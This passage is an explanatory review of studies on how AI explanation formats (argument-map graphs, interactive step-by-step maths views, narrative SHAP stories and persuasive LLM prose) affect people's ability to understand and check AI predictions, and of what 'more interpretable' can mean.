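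The type of error may also explain some of the difference between verbal and visual puzzles. Before the experiment, two people checked the explanations that GPT-5.4 had written for wrong answers. On verbal puzzles, the typical fault was a bad inference from true facts, while on visual puzzles, false statements about the picture were especially common. The researchers chose the wrong answers in the experiment to reflect this pattern. A graph of inferences is well suited to exposing a bad inference but gives little help with a false fact.

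The experiment also doesn't compare structured explanations with ordinary free text. The text version came from the argument map and kept its organisation, with headings for conclusions and bullet points for premises. The graph might have had a larger advantage over ordinary paragraphs, because readers would have had to find that structure themselves. The graph version combined a diagram with shortened wording, colours and collapsible branches, any of which could have helped or hurt. Every group received an explanation, so we can't tell whether either version was better than none.

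The researchers warn that their results for visual explanations apply to abstract argument maps and not to all graphical explanations. The scene graphs in the 2020 study by Alipour and colleagues, for instance, were linked to boxes in the image, so people could see what each part of the graph referred to.

### Interactive text, programs and graphs

In October 2025, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how well 125 students could check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats:

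- *Plain text:* the usual step-by-step reasoning of a language model, all on one page.
- *Interactive text:* the same steps, which the student moves through one at a time.
- *Interactive program:* each step as a line of simplified code, with a panel that tracks the values.
- *Interactive graph:* quantities as nodes and operations as the lines between them, also revealed one step at a time.

All three interactive versions also put the problem beside the solution, added a summary of the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

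Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. Students had to judge whether each solution was right and, if not, find the faulty step.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly (%) | Faulty step found (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
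| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

Finding the faulty step is a more informative measure than judging whether a solution is correct. A student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more than any group achieved, but would still have had to pick the faulty step from the four to seven in each solution. The task resembles the audits Leng and colleagues ran on named steps, except that here a person has to spot the fault.

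Students were significantly more accurate with each interactive format than with plain text on both measures of accuracy, but the number of solutions they judged correctly did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats. No two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report an overall difference in time, but they give the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for time as for both accuracy measures, so the reported result for time is probably a copying error.

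### How much came from the graph

The share of faulty steps that people found rose by 13.2 points from plain to interactive text, and by another 5.9 points from interactive text to the graph. This suggests that interactive text accounts for roughly two thirds of the graph's advantage over plain text. For judging whether a solution was right, the corresponding gains were 7.1 and 5.0 points.

The extra gain from the graph may be due to chance, although with about 30 students per format, the study could also have been too small to detect a real difference of this size. Interactivity alone may not explain the 13.2 points, because the interactive text also had the summary, the colours and a clear division into steps. A better test would add a static graph and a static text with the same summary and colours. So far, there is strong evidence that a well-designed page helps people check reasoning,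 but only weak evidence that the graph format is responsible.

In this study, students' ratings broadly matched their performance. They were least satisfied with plain text, which also led to the worst results, and most satisfied with the graph. They found the program most engaging, but the largest share wanted to use interactive text to study mathematics.

The results may differ from those for *Graphionale*'s verbal puzzles because the two studies compared graphs with different kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues used dense paragraphs, whereas *Graphionale*'s text already had headings and bullet points. The mathematics graphs also appeared one step at a time, while 17.5% of the people who used graphs for verbal puzzles complained about complicated branching. The students in the mathematics study already knew the material, so its results may not apply to people checking an argument on an unfamiliar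 subject.

### The case for connected prose

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that an explanation should read as a story with a beginning, middle and end rather than be broken into parts. They start from SHAP, a method that gives each input a number for how much it pushed a prediction up or down.

In one example, a model predicts that a 22-year-old renter who wants to borrow 3,632 euros is a good credit risk. A descriptive explanation lists the inputs in order of importance with their numbers, such as +0.13 for the amount and −0.12 for age. A narrative explanation uses the same evidence but also describes how the inputs combine. The size of the loan counts against the applicant, age nearly cancels this out, and several smaller factors then tip the decision towards good risk.

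Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic measures of narrative quality. Several rely on perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a language model finds a text. One measure shuffles the sentences and calculates

continuity = (perplexity after shuffling − perplexity before) / perplexity before

Order should matter more in a story than in a list. In the credit example, the narrative scores (22.89 − 15.10) / 15.10 = 0.52 and the description scores 0.40. Across six datasets, text written by language models generally scored higher on the measures than text from fixed templates.

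This is evidence about style, not understanding, and Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they did not run a large-scale human evaluation. They show that conventional measures give good scores to an empty text, which explains that "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". But one of their own measures has the same weakness. It combines fluency with varied wording, using the share of two-word sequences that are distinct:

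fluency and diversity = (share of distinct word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

The empty text scores 0.94² / ln(17.37) = 0.31, and the real narrative scores 0.92² / ln(15.10), which is also 0.31.

A narrative can read well and still contradict the prediction it explains. For an applicant whom the model considered a good risk, one method's narrative ended by saying that the loan amount had tipped the prediction toward "a higher risk classification". The same method had the highest average continuity score on that dataset. A reader could catch the contradiction by comparing the last sentence with the prediction, but none of the seven measures includes that comparison.

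### What happens when people read the stories

In *Tell Me a Story!*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP numbers into short stories. Members of the public found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. In a separate survey, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions, half of them using a story and half using the standard SHAP plot.

| Question | Correct with story (%) | Correct with plot (%) |
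|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| How would changes in two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7 | 48.5 |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6 | 61.7 |

The first two differences are statistically significant. People took about 10.6% longer with the stories. On a fourth question, their own lending decisions matched the model's equally often (44.1%) with either format. The largest gain is the least surprising, because the researchers told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary and then asked people to pick the best summary. The comparison shows that a story is easier to understand than a technical plot, but not that it is better than a plain list of sentences or a graph labeled in ordinary words.

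Five of the data scientists Martens and colleagues surveyed objected that the stories made assumptions. One described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". A printed example supports the concern, because the applicant's record lists him as a renter but the story describes him as living in his own house.

A larger experiment tested whether narrative explanations improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a prose explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

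The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.44), but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests that they followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. About 30% of the people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read a persuasive one, but this difference could be due to chance.

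The two studies do not contradict each other, because they measured different things. A story can help people understand the reasons for a prediction without helping them decide whether the prediction is right. Marusich and colleagues did not test a list or a graph, so their result is a reason not to expect too much of prose, but it is not evidence that another format works better.

### What "more interpretable" can mean

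Researchers who call one explanation more interpretable than another may mean that people like it more, understand it better, or make better decisions with it. Even within a single format, an explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US state pension. During practice, some received useful explanations, some received explanations with no new information, and some received none.

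People who received useful explanations made smaller errors in a later test than those who received empty ones (p = 0.0025). They also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Yet people rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference in errors.

People can also say they prefer one kind of explanation but rate another higher after using both. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) found that participants said they preferred graphs but rated them lower than text after using them. Text also led to better understanding in an objective test. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of explanations for a robot's behaviour, 20 people chose layered explanations over flat ones in 45 of 80 comparisons. Neither kind significantly improved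 their predictions of what the robot would do, although a sample that small could easily miss an effect.

When readers must decide whether to accept an AI's answer, an explanation is most usefully called interpretable if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. By that standard, *Graphionale*'s graphs were more interpretable than its text on hard verbal puzzles and less interpretable on visual ones, regardless of the ratings. A bank that has to tell a customer why it refused a loan may care more about comprehension, and the stories of Martens and colleagues have better support on that measure. Anyone claiming that one format is more interpretable therefore has to specify the task, the readers and the measure.

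Preference still matters, because an explanation can't help someone who doesn't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) showed people explanations as highlighting, bar charts or text, and reported that they often spent surprisingly little time on them. *Graphionale*'s participants had to pass attention checks and could earn a bonus for accuracy, but in ordinary use, people who find a graph tiring might not open it and would then lose its help with the AI's mistakes.
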